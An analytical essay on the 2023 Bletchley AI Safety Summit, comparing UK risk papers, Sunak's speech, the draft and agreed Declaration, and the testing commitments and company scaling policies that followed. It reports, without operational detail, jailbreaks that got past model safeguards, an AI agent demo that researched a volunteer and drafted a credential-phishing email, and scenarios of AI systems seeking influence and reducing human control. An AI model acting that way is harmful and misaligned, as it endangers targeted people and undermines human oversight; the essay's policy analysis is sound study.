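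In the scenario "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers of the late 2020s combine existing systems into capable, surprisingly independent agents with few safety measures. Cyber-attacks on infrastructure and public services become much more frequent and severe. In 2030, intelligence services begin to find terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with these tools. The annex mentions biological weapons nowhere else. In "AI 'Wild West'", criminals use various moderately capable systems for fraud, voice cloning and the theft of trade secrets, while organisations struggle to cope with cyber-attacks. The remaining scenarios are mainly about lost jobs, a system that might get round its own safety measures, and AI that disappoints.

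GO-Science gave much more space to loss of control than to weapons. It found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI might threaten humanity's existence, but reported that many experts considered this highly unlikely. It also thought that focusing on unpredictable future dangers at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient, because measures against today's harms would probably be good preparation for some later ones.

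### Annex B and the risks to 2025

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers a much shorter period. It lists no authors or reviewers, and was published as an annex to a discussion paper that did not represent government policy. It draws on research, expert opinion, public information and intelligence assessments, but has no footnotes, so an outsider cannot tell which of these supports a given judgement. It does not cover military uses of AI.

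The paper includes a "probability yardstick", a chart that assigns percentages to words. "Unlikely" means a chance of 25 to 35%, "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. Annex A has the same chart.

The UK government said that digital risks such as cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images were the most likely to occur by 2025 and would have the greatest impact. Risks to politics and society, including manipulation and deception, would grow to be equally significant. Physical risks would probably rise as organisations built AI into infrastructure.

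Officials expected cyber-attacks to become faster, larger and more effective. They noted that experiments in discovering software flaws and avoiding detection were much less mature, and judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. On the probability yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between a quarter and roughly a third, which is higher than the word suggests in everyday speech.

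"Weapon instruction" comes last of the six most significant risks, and covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons together. Officials thought that generative AI could help violent non-state actors assemble the necessary knowledge, and that companies' safeguards against this varied in quality. Attackers would still have to acquire components, equipment and tacit knowledge. These barriers had been falling, and AI could make them fall faster. Even so, the need for physical supply chains would almost certainly continue to hinder anyone using AI for a sophisticated physical attack. Officials saw a realistic possibility that AI would accelerate biotechnology by 2025, but expected any resulting increase in risk to come later.

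The paper that drew on intelligence assessments therefore treated cyber-attacks as a much more likely short-term threat than biological weapons. Likelihood alone does not determine which deserved more of the summit's time, because a rare attack that kills thousands of people may matter more than a common one that steals money, and governments may need to start work on a danger years before it arrives. But the paper's judgement on biological weapons was cautious and gave little reason to expect an AI-assisted biological attack soon.

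The same annex is the source of one of the discussion paper's most confident statements, that AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. This is compatible with the finding that current uplift was limited, because officials were nearly certain that the barriers would keep falling but much less certain how far.

| | Discussion paper | Annex A | Annex B |
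|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2023 and the following years, with no fixed end | To 2030 | To 2025 |
| Confidence | Mixed; frequent notes of expert disagreement | Scenarios without probabilities | Firm on many points, with a probability yardstick |
| Cyber | Full section; balance of attack and defence uncertain | Prominent in two of five scenarios | In the top-ranked group of risks |
| Biology | Full section; current impact limited | One mention, in one scenario | Last of six main risks |
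| Chemistry | Shares the section on biology | No discussion of chemical weapons | Shares the entry on biology |
| Disinformation | Full section | High on the list of present risks likely to grow | In the second group, with growing importance |
| Loss of control | Full section; likelihood disputed | Long discussion; many experts think an existential threat highly unlikely | Almost absent |

### Jailbreaks, open-weight models and the case for outside testing

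Some of the discussion paper's most influential material is outside its sections on biology and cyber-attacks. Before covering particular harms, the paper describes conditions that could make many of them worse, three of which are directly relevant to misuse.

The UK government could cite several academic studies from 2023 to support its finding that simple jailbreaks often defeated safeguards. More unusual jailbreaks could be even more effective. Researchers had also found ways to generate jailbreaks automatically, and models that accept images seemed especially vulnerable. The underlying problem remained unsolved despite thousands of papers on making AI systems more robust.

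The claim that users could cheaply remove an open-weight model's safety features or strengthen its abilities has large consequences but much weaker support, since its footnote cites a Washington Post news article. The same footnote mentions a proposed method of making harmful changes more expensive, which officials thought too new to assess. Sandbrink similarly warned that, in biology, people could remove a published model's safeguards and circulate harmful versions.

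Officials did not conclude that developers should keep their models closed. They valued open release for research and noted that an unskilled person might find a model on a company's servers easier to misuse. Closed access also did not fully contain a model's abilities, since researchers had used answers from GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, an open model without the same safety features. GO-Science added that having only a few closed models might mean fewer opportunities for misuse, but a security flaw or bias in one of them could spread to everything built on it.

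Officials described model testing as ad hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practice. Testers could observe how a model responded, but they could not try every input. They could also study its internal workings, but researchers had so far explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models. Governments had little capacity to check models from outside. GO-Science observed that the most extensive evaluations tended to come from developers, with limited peer review.

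Together these findings support outside testing, even if models at the time gave malicious users little extra help. Developers could train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but such safeguards often failed, so somebody had to test what the model could do without them. For an open-weight model, this had to happen before release because nobody could recall the copies afterwards. Developers also had weak incentives to test thoroughly. Officials compared the situation to carbon emissions, because society would bear much of the harm while competition rewarded companies for moving quickly. Without common standards, outsiders could not easily tell a careful company test from a superficial one.

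Papers on biology also recommended evaluating models. Soice and colleagues wanted independent specialists to evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. Sandbrink proposed external audits before release, including tests of models that the auditors had modified or given extra tools. Carter and colleagues listed evaluations among the safeguards that developers should adopt widely.

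The argument does not establish that the tests would work, because an outside body would have to start with the same immature methods as the companies. It might discover a dangerous ability, but a clean result would be weak evidence that a model was safe. The argument also applies to testers outside government, since a university or a specialist firm could be just as independent of the developers.

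All three groups of biology researchers also wanted better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would hinder a would-be attacker whichever model or design tool they had used, including an untested open-weight model. The discussion paper mentioned weak points in supply chains but not DNA screening, so a reader could easily conclude that the biological problem lay almost entirely in the models.

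### The press release and Sunak's speech

In the press release for the papers, the UK government acknowledged "a range of views" about the risks of frontier AI. It did not mention that current uplift was limited, that nobody had yet compared models with web search, that practical barriers remained or that defenders might gain as much as attackers. It referred several times to intelligence assessments, which Annex B lists among its sources but the other two papers do not. Its description of the summit's subjects largely repeated the September introduction, but it also promised some discussion of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety.

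In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said the reports provided "a stark warning". He began with the possibility that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, then turned to terrorism, and then to cyber-attacks, disinformation and fraud. Annex B has nearly the opposite order. He also said the published material included an assessment by the intelligence communities, but officials had claimed only that intelligence assessments were among their sources.

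Sunak kept some of this caution in his speech. He said that AI "could" make such weapons easier to build if people got this wrong, and did not claim that it already had. But nearly all his explicit doubts were about losing control of AI. He placed that risk among the "most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it and reported that some experts thought it would never happen. A later remark about how "uncertain and unlikely these risks are" might cover weapons too, although it comes straight after the passage on loss of control. He did not mention that experts also disagreed about biological misuse.

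A short speech cannot include every qualification in three long papers. Still, the omissions all made misuse sound better established than it was.

After describing the risks, Sunak said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", a phrase the Taskforce had used in September. He exaggerated, since officials had cited in the discussion paper tests by an outside group, ARC Evals, on agents built from GPT-4 and Claude, as well as academic work on jailbreaks. Sunak also argued that governments should do the testing because only they could properly assess risks to national security, a reason missing from the papers. This argument is most persuasive for weapons and state secrets, and less so for bias or misinformation, which universities can study well.

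He argued against early legislation, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would build up its ability to test models through a new AI Safety Institute, which he announced would examine new types of AI for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

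## From the leaked draft to the agreed text

The October papers did not commit any government, including the UK's, to anything. The Declaration, which officials called the communiqué before the summit, had to be acceptable to 28 countries and the EU. The news agency Bloomberg obtained a draft dated 16 October, and three days later *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted parts of it. The agreed text kept the references to cybersecurity and biotechnology and the word "catastrophic", but dropped the word "dangerous" and a clause about AI systems trying to gain influence.

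### The draft and its limits as evidence

Bloomberg quoted roughly 175 words of the draft, a small fraction of the length of the agreed text. The reporters presumably chose the most striking passages, so a phrase missing from their article may still have been in the draft. The article doesn't show, for instance, whether the draft mentioned disinformation or bias, both of which are in the final version.

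The origin of two of the longer quotations, on developers' responsibility and on transparency, is slightly uncertain because Milligan and Deutsch attributed the list containing them to the draft "and other documents". The draft is the most likely source, since both quotations are very close to the final wording. The reference to cybersecurity and biotechnology is available only in paraphrase, so its exact wording is unknown.

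The National, an Emirati newspaper, also reported on the leak, but it relied on Bloomberg and repeated the same sentences. It added two phrases, "shared approach" and "appropriate measures", without making clear which document they came from. "Shared approach" isn't in the Declaration, but that is weak evidence that anyone removed it.

Officials wanted to settle the wording by 25 October, and they seem to have done so. The Austrian parliament's register lists a restricted EU document of that date, the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023), subtitled "Final version of the communiqué". On 27 October the member states' representatives in Brussels treated the endorsement as an item that needed no discussion, according to the Council's *Summary Record* (2023). The same day, the Council asked each delegation to vote yes or no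 in its *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023). All of them had voted in favour by the evening of 30 October, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2023).

The delegations voted on the version of 25 October, so substantive changes after that date are unlikely. The governments therefore made their revisions in about nine days, and the discussions at Bletchley Park came too late to affect them. The UK also published its discussion papers on 25 October. Some governments may have seen the papers earlier, but the public could not compare the evidence with the communiqué while officials were still negotiating.

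### The two versions compared

| Draft of 16 October | Agreed text | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" | No longer describes the capabilities as a threat |
| "potentially dangerous" (twice) | "potentially harmful" (twice) | Very little |
| "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" | Drops a technical term used by model testers |
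| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Very little; perhaps slightly stronger |
| "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" | Misuse and control no longer rank above other frontier risks |
| "may seek to increase their own influence" | "relating to alignment with human intent" | Replaces a specific fear with a general problem |
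| "not fully understood" | "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" | Adds a consequence |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Leaves more to each country's judgement |
| "AI must be designed" | "AI should be designed" | A duty becomes a recommendation |
| Concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology (Bloomberg's paraphrase) | "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Both fields remain |

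The word "dangerous" appears four times in the quoted passages of the leaked draft and nowhere in the agreed text. Its removal is too consistent to be ordinary editing. Someone probably objected to the word, or the drafters expected that someone would.

The loss matters most in the sentence about catastrophe. The ability to translate between a hundred languages is significant but threatens no one, so a reader who had never seen the draft might wonder why catastrophic harm should come from a model's "significant" capabilities. "Significant" harm probably became "serious" harm because the sentence would otherwise have used "significant" twice.

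Shevlane and colleagues had also used the term "dangerous capabilities" in May for the abilities that testers should look for. Leaving it out weakened the Declaration's link to the research on which the UK was building its testing programme. The neutral wording has some merit, though, because dual-use skills also have beneficial uses.

The change that most weakened the UK's emphasis on misuse was the removal of the draft's ranking of risks. The draft described misuse and problems of control as the source of the "most significant" frontier risks, in line with the UK's September introduction. The agreed text describes them as a source of "substantial" risks that "may" arise. A government more worried about bias or unemployment could accept this wording without agreeing that misuse came first.

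The draft also briefly described one way people might lose control of AI, in which systems "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". This was the more disputed of the two routes in the UK's discussion paper. The governments replaced this wording with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do, so the new phrase also covers a system that doesn't seek influence but misreads an instruction and, for example, deletes a hospital's records. The phrase is a poorer fit for the other route, in which people gradually hand over too many decisions, because that could happen even with a perfectly obedient system.

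Some readers noticed how mild the agreed text was. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss catastrophic risks, a comment on the post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* pointed out that the wording "stops short" of mentioning or alluding to an AI takeover. The commenter still gave the declaration about a B+, slightly better than they had expected.

Other changes look more routine. Diplomats commonly prefer "should" to "must" in a non-binding text. "Clear" metrics for evaluating models would have been hard to promise in October 2023, when testers had no common standards. But the replacement, "appropriate", lets two countries measure the same model in different ways and both meet the commitment.

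One revision broadened the group with a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The draft placed this responsibility on developers of unusually powerful and potentially dangerous capabilities, while the final version places it on everyone developing frontier AI and singles out the most powerful systems.

The UK kept the reference to "catastrophic" harm, which Bloomberg had treated as the UK's main aim by putting it in the headline. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the UK had also proposed an annual "state of the science" report by an expert panel, and a person familiar with the talks expected follow-up meetings every six months. Neither plan is in the Declaration, though the countries backed a scientific report separately at the summit.

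### Who asked for the changes

No public record found so far shows which government asked for which change. The Council's notices give dates and votes but no arguments. Milligan and Deutsch mention some requests from the European Commission but do not link them to specific wording.

The fullest later account from the British side is an interview with Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He said the organisers had always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin", while cooperation among Western countries was more substantial. He thought the timing had helped because China felt well behind in AI that autumn, and he doubted that even such a modest text would have been possible by the following May. He valued the Declaration for putting some "language that could be agreed" in writing while conditions were favourable. The interviewer,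 Jordan Schneider, objected that Bletchley had been an easy case, because governments can readily agree that a new technology is important. Clifford thought that was fair. He didn't attribute any of the wording to a particular country.

His account is some evidence against the obvious guess that China had the alarming words removed. When he visited the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, before the summit, its staff talked about AI systems that copy themselves and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. He was struck by how closely their list of risks resembled the ones he knew from Western discussions of AI safety. But a research institute does not speak for its government's negotiators, so China may still have asked for a calmer text. Any of the other governments could have done so too. The UK, which was still revising the draft when Bloomberg published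 its article, may also have softened some phrases on its own initiative.

### The paragraph on frontier risks, sentence by sentence

In the first of the paragraph's six sentences, the governments define frontier AI broadly enough to include biological design tools, though they don't name any. The requirement to match or exceed "today's most advanced models" is a workable test for a chatbot but an awkward one for a program that only designs proteins, unless it is compared only with other such programs. The grammar leaves open whether narrow systems have to pass the test at all.

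The second sentence introduces misuse, which it calls "intentional", and issues of control, which it calls "unintended". The governments did not say who might misuse a model. The sentence does not reflect the UK's interest in non-state actors, so its ordinary meaning covers a criminal gang as well as a government's own hackers, although nothing in it draws attention to them.

In the third sentence, the governments attribute "these issues" partly to people not fully understanding what the models can do. This explains problems of control well, but it explains misuse much less well, because a fraudster who clones a voice relies on the technology to behave as expected. It applies to misuse mainly in that developers cannot guard against a harmful use they have not foreseen.

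The Declaration's most frequently cited phrase is in the fourth sentence, where the governments say they are especially concerned by "such risks" in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. "Such risks" refers to both misuse and problems of control, so the concern about these two fields is not limited to misuse. It also covers cases where no one wanted to do harm. For example, if a company tells an AI agent to test the security of its network, the agent might also break into a supplier's network. An AI system running an automated laboratory might carry out an experiment that nobody intended and produce something toxic.

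The sentence in the Declaration covers more than misuse, though there is good evidence that the UK, as host, had misuse in mind. Its October papers deal with biology almost entirely under that heading. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries the UK government published as chair, lists the summit's first roundtable, held on the day the countries agreed the Declaration, as "Risks to Global Safety from Frontier AI Misuse". But the other governments agreed to the wider sentence, not to the UK's papers.

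The second half of the sentence adds places where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". The UK's discussion paper had treated disinformation as a form of misuse, but the declaration treats it as an existing problem that AI could make worse. The governments made the same distinction when they asked developers to prevent "misuse and issues of control, and the amplification of other risks". Agence Europe's *EU and some twenty countries adopt Bletchley Declaration* (2023), a news brief, listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation together as risks needing particular emphasis. The list fairly reports what concerned the governments, since "especially concerned" applies to both halves of the sentence, but it leaves out the distinction they drew.

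The distinction is not very solid. Criminals were breaking into computers long before chatbots existed, and officials expected AI mainly to amplify these attacks by making them faster, larger and more effective. The wording did bring disinformation into the paragraph on frontier risks, whereas the UK's September introduction had left misinformation to other forums.

The fifth sentence refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" supports the wider reading of the fourth sentence. The governments did not give a probability, a date or a definition of catastrophe, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had suggested thresholds for deaths and for damage in dollars. A government that considered such harm remote could therefore sign as readily as one that expected it within two years.

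In the paragraph's sixth sentence, the Bletchley Declaration calls "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of possible responses "especially urgent". It does not call the responses themselves urgent. The sentence may be the best supported in the paragraph, given how little anyone had measured by then.

The Declaration does not contain the words "dual-use", "weapon", "chemical", "biological", "nuclear", "jailbreak", "attack", "terrorist" or "criminal". "Misuse" occurs twice, and "cybersecurity" and "biotechnology" once each. The governments thus named misuse as a danger without describing how anyone would carry it out, and they avoided the question of whether open-weight models make it easier.

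### "Biotechnology" in place of "biological attacks"

The UK's September introduction had warned of biological attacks, and Sunak's speech of chemical and biological weapons. The declaration instead named biotechnology, a whole field in which people also make vaccines, insulin and enzymes for washing powder. This indicated where harm might occur but not what it would be. It could be a terrorist's weapon, the accidental escape of an engineered organism, or a newly designed protein with an effect its designer had not predicted. The declaration leaves out chemical weapons, unless one counts them under "such as". "Cybersecurity" is the name of a field too, but the change matters less there because most people who hear of a cybersecurity risk will think of an attack anyway.

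The broad word let the signatories leave several matters open. They did not have to decide whether AI already helped would-be attackers, which the UK's own paper called unclear, because a minister could be concerned about risks in the field without believing that current chatbots can help anyone build a weapon. They could also avoid saying whether they feared terrorists, states or careless laboratories, and so which of these their policies should address. And they did not have to discuss remedies outside AI, such as the screening of DNA orders that biosecurity researchers wanted. A statement about biological weapons would have raised all these questions, and 28 countries would have struggled to agree on answers in nine days.

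Bloomberg's paraphrase of the draft already has "biotechnology", so the word was probably in the text by 16 October, before the last round of changes. Nearly all the countries at Bletchley belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, so they would have had little reason to refuse to name biological weapons. Negotiators therefore may not have weakened a stronger phrase. The UK may simply have chosen a general term to keep arguments over the document to a minimum.

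Later readers have sometimes restored the missing words. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a paper on policy and technology, gives "cyberattacks or biological weapons" as examples of misuse in its summary of the Declaration. Neither phrase is in the text, though they are a reasonable guess at what the hosts had in mind. The summary also assigns developers "primary responsibility" for safety, whereas the governments had called that responsibility only "particularly strong".

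## How safety testing was tied to misuse

The governments at Bletchley were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they agreed no measure specific to either field. The UK's main practical answer was to test models. The reasoning behind that answer has five steps:

1. Someone names a harm to prevent, such as criminals breaking into people's bank accounts.
2. Specialists work out which abilities of a model would help to cause it.
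3. Testers find out whether the model has those abilities, and ideally how much uplift they give an attacker.
4. Testers find out whether the safeguards stop people from using those abilities.
5. Someone decides whether to release the model, restrict it (to verified customers, for instance) or delay it.

A mistake at any step spoils the later ones. If specialists pick the wrong abilities, the testers will measure something irrelevant, and unless someone has decided beforehand which result would be too dangerous, the score will have no consequence. The documents of late 2023 cover the early steps much better than the last one.

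| Step | Where the documents of 2023 deal with it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The Declaration; the UK's October papers | How much harm is unacceptable |
| Ability | *Emerging processes* | How much of an ability is dangerous |
| Capability test | *Emerging processes*; the statement of 2 November | Which methods to trust |
| Safeguard test | *Emerging processes*; the AI Safety Institute's remit | How long safeguards must hold, and against whom |
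| Decision | *Emerging processes*; the companies' own policies | Who outside the company could stop a release |

### The Declaration's paragraph on developers

The Declaration connects testing with misuse only in its paragraph on developers. There the governments said that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". They also encouraged everyone involved to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", particularly to prevent misuse and problems of control.

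The governments asked for openness about plans but not about results. The paragraph containing this request does not mention outside testers or the timing of release. A developer could follow its wording by testing its own model and publishing a plan, even if it kept the results private and released the model regardless of them. The countries' own role in testing appears only in the declaration's agenda, which also mentions public sector capability.

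### Emerging Processes

The UK had published much more detailed ideas five days earlier, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Six of the paper's nine areas repeated what companies had promised the White House in July, and a seventh was "responsible capability scaling", a plan for managing risk as models improve. The UK government added monitoring for misuse and controls on training data.

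UK officials kept the term "dangerous capabilities", which was dropped from the Declaration. They defined these as abilities that could cause significant harm through misuse or accident, and gave three examples to test for: offensive cyber skills, deception and manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They also wanted tests for bias, poor security and behaviour that neither users nor developers intended. Misuse was therefore one of several reasons to test, even in the UK's own guidance.

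Under the proposal, developers would test at four stages. Before training a model, a developer would study earlier or similar models to predict what the new one might do. It would then test the new model during training, before release, and at intervals after release. The early tests matter because someone could steal a dangerous model even if the developer never meant to release it.

Outside testers would need access to the whole system, including its filters, and enough time to test it. They would also need to be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), because anyone who obtained a copy could do the same. For tests involving national security, officials suggested a secure setting and staff with security clearance.

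The passage on risk thresholds comes closest to linking tests to a decision. A developer would state in advance what level of risk it would not accept, such as a significant increase in cyber-attacks or fraud. It would then translate that level into observations specific enough for people with the same information to agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold. Because a model's abilities can grow faster than expected, the developer would also set an earlier warning threshold. If the model crossed a threshold, the developer would tell the government, add the protections it had promised and reassess the remaining risk. It would be prepared to pause if the protections were not ready.

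Officials conceded that nobody could yet list observations that would reliably reveal every risk, so they wanted developers to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings too. They proposed no threshold of their own and left each company to decide, after consulting others, how much extra fraud was too much.

To limit misuse after a model's release, the UK government suggested filters on both requests and answers, limits on accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, and identity checks that become stricter as access becomes riskier. It also suggested that companies rehearse withdrawing a model quickly. Officials acknowledged that filters block innocent requests and that keeping usage logs for a long time intrudes on privacy. Most of these measures work only when people use the model through the company's servers.

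Controls on training data apply earlier, before the model is trained. A developer would search the data for material on weapons manufacture or terrorism and remove what seemed too dangerous, with help from biosecurity experts because a layperson might not recognise it. If this works, the model never gains the dangerous ability and there is less need for safeguards, which is particularly useful for an open-weight model. Officials doubted that this would be enough alone, because models can increasingly infer things that were not in their data.

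### The companies' policies

The UK government had asked leading companies to describe their policies in the same nine areas. According to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October. Inflection was added late, bringing the government's list to seven.

Anthropic's policy had the clearest connection between a test and a decision. *Responsible Capability Scaling* sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably, or no better than a search engine could. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or show some ability to act autonomously. For misuse, the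 difference between the two levels was therefore how much a model helped beyond what those sources already offered. Anthropic placed its model Claude at level 2 and had not yet defined level 4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safety procedures fell behind the level its models had reached. It added that higher levels might require red teamers to have tried and failed to draw out catastrophic behaviour, not just a promise to do red teaming. Terms such as "substantially" are hard to test, and IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared the policy with the UK's guidance, recommended that Anthropic and other companies define verifiable risk thresholds. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* also acknowledged that reliable evaluations were difficult to build.

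In its update for the summit, OpenAI (2023) described tests it had run before releasing GPT-4. It had outside specialists examine whether the model could help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for anyone to acquire such weapons. The comparison gave a rough measure of uplift, of the kind UK officials had just said was missing from the research. OpenAI did not state how many people or questions were involved, so the hours saved are hard to interpret.

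OpenAI did not publish rules for acting on such findings until December. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would score each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below, and stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. But OpenAI would set the scores itself, and its chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions.

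In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues assessed how far the six companies followed the government's list. They counted 42 practices in it, and a team of 15 gave each company up to two points for each practice. The scores ran from 48% for Meta to 82% for Anthropic, the only company that had published a scaling policy. None of the six met the practice of preparing to withdraw a model in a worst case of misuse. The reviewers scored what the companies had written and could not check what the companies did. They also gave every practice equal weight, so having no plan to stop a catastrophe lowered a company's score no more than a poor answer on labelling AI-generated pictures.

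The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). In it, Nate Soares asked what governments would do if tests revealed a danger and the leading companies stopped, but smaller groups were not far behind. The UK had published no answer to this question. Soares also wanted independent actuaries to assess each company's risk. His colleague Matthew Gray noted that Microsoft's policy did not mention biological risks or catastrophes, whereas Google DeepMind's gave help with assembling a bioweapon as an example of what could go wrong.

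### The demonstrations and the first roundtable

On the first day of the summit, researchers from the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce gave delegates ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute later wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluation research.

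For the work on misuse, specialists at Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into stages and each stage into tasks, then scored language models against experts on those tasks. They concluded that the models might make a novice more capable or faster at a limited number of tasks. The specialists relied on their own judgement for the scores and had no comparison group of novices working without a model, so the study did not measure how much the models helped novices. The institute's example was a convincing fake social media profile, which has more to do with disinformation than with breaking into computers.

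The researchers also compared models with web search. The two often gave people broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. In some uses a model could also coach the user and troubleshoot, which a search engine does not do. Working with the company Faculty AI, the researchers used basic prompts to get past a model's safeguards immediately and obtain help with a dual-use task. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. In some cases they needed no jailbreak because the harmful request did not trigger the safeguards.

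A demonstration on bias was arguably a better experiment than the cyber study because it had a controlled comparison. Researchers described a teenager interested in French and history to a language model and asked for career advice. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when they said the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time when they said the parents were less affluent. The better design of the bias test suggests that misuse dominated the testing agenda for some reason other than being easier to measure.

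The same day, delegates at the first roundtable, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, discussed misuse. According to the summary that the UK government published as chair, the best current models "make it slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks, including cyber-attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. Even with "slightly", this claim is firmer than the UK's discussion paper, in which officials had called it unclear whether models added anything to web search. The summary cites no study, so it is evidence of what participants thought rather than of what tests had found.

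It then predicts that this small effect would grow, as models would very likely become more capable and easier for attackers to obtain. Company safeguards therefore needed to be "complemented by government action", with cooperation especially on testing. The case for government testing thus depended more on this expected trend than on what models could do in 2023. Participants in the fifth roundtable, on company policies, went further and called those policies a baseline that did not replace government standards and regulation. They also wanted standardised benchmarks from trusted third parties such as the new British and American institutes.

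People with concerns other than misuse also supported testing. Participants in other roundtables asked for rigorous testing because they worried about unpredictable abilities and loss of control, and they asked for evaluations that included effects on society.

### One example: phishing

Phishing for passwords shows how the five steps worked in practice and where they stopped. The familiar harms are stolen money, stolen data, or access to an employer's network. The relevant abilities are researching a target, writing a message the target will believe, and managing the rest of the scam.

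OpenAI had experts test GPT-4 for the first two. The model was weak at identifying targets and using recent information, so the experts did not consider it a ready-made improvement on existing tools, but it could draft realistic messages when given suitable background on a target. A demonstration at the summit, based on work by the evaluation group METR (formerly ARC Evals), covered the third. As the AI Safety Institute described it, researchers told an AI agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately in one attempt, and drafted an email, but failed to complete the steps needed to send it.

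OpenAI responded to its findings by training GPT-4 to refuse malicious cyber requests and expanding its monitoring. Its update reports no test of whether the model refused such requests after the training. Faculty AI's results give some reason to doubt that it did, but the institute did not name the model or the task, so the results cannot settle the question for GPT-4.

The decision to release a model is the least visible part of the process. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft board had to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability, and GPT-4 was the first it reviewed. OpenAI did not say what finding would have led the board to refuse. There were also options between releasing a model and withholding it, such as the UK's suggestion of looser filters for verified organisations. This would suit a company that trains its staff to recognise phishing, which needs realistic examples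 that a model cannot provide if it refuses every such request.

### The statement of 2 November

On the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government, as chair, published a statement of the outcome. The governments present were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

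Eighteen of the 28 countries behind the Declaration were not parties to the statement on safety testing, among them China, India, Brazil and all three African signatories. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain took part only through the EU. Some accounts at the time were unclear about this. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* attributed the ambition to invest in public testing and share results to "participants in the summit", which a reader would naturally take to mean everyone. Digital Watch's *Agreement on testing new AI models between developers and governments* correctly noted that China had signed the Declaration but did not endorse the testing agreement. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, also distinguished between the two texts.

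The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". The words "misuse", "cyber" and "biological" do not appear in their statement. "National security" covers hacking and weapons, and the participants said they were building on the Declaration. However, they could equally have used the statement to justify tests for bias. As in *Emerging processes*, misuse was one reason for testing, but not the only one.

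The participants agreed that models should be tested both before and after release. Developers would design and run safety tests, and governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluated models developed in their own countries. All ten companies had their headquarters in the United States, the UK or France. The other seven countries would therefore depend largely on results that those three chose to share, where sharing was safe and appropriate, although the statement preserved every government's responsibility to protect its own citizens.

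Most of the models the UK wanted to test came from American companies, so under the statement the US government had the main responsibility for their outside evaluation. The British institute would need the companies' consent to test them.

The statement does not oblige companies to hand over their models. It sets no period for pre-release testing, no level of access for testers and no result that would block a release. British officials later described it more strongly. In *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report from February, Hogarth (2024) wrote that companies had agreed "that governments should test their models before they are released". Under the statement itself, governments would see that external evaluations were carried out, but a private firm could perform them. Hogarth also counted nine companies, probably because he treated Google and Google DeepMind as one.

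### From two fields to a testing programme

The UK's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute, which replaced the Taskforce the same day. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described the institute's first task as preparing to test the models expected in 2024, but did not mention hacking or weapons.

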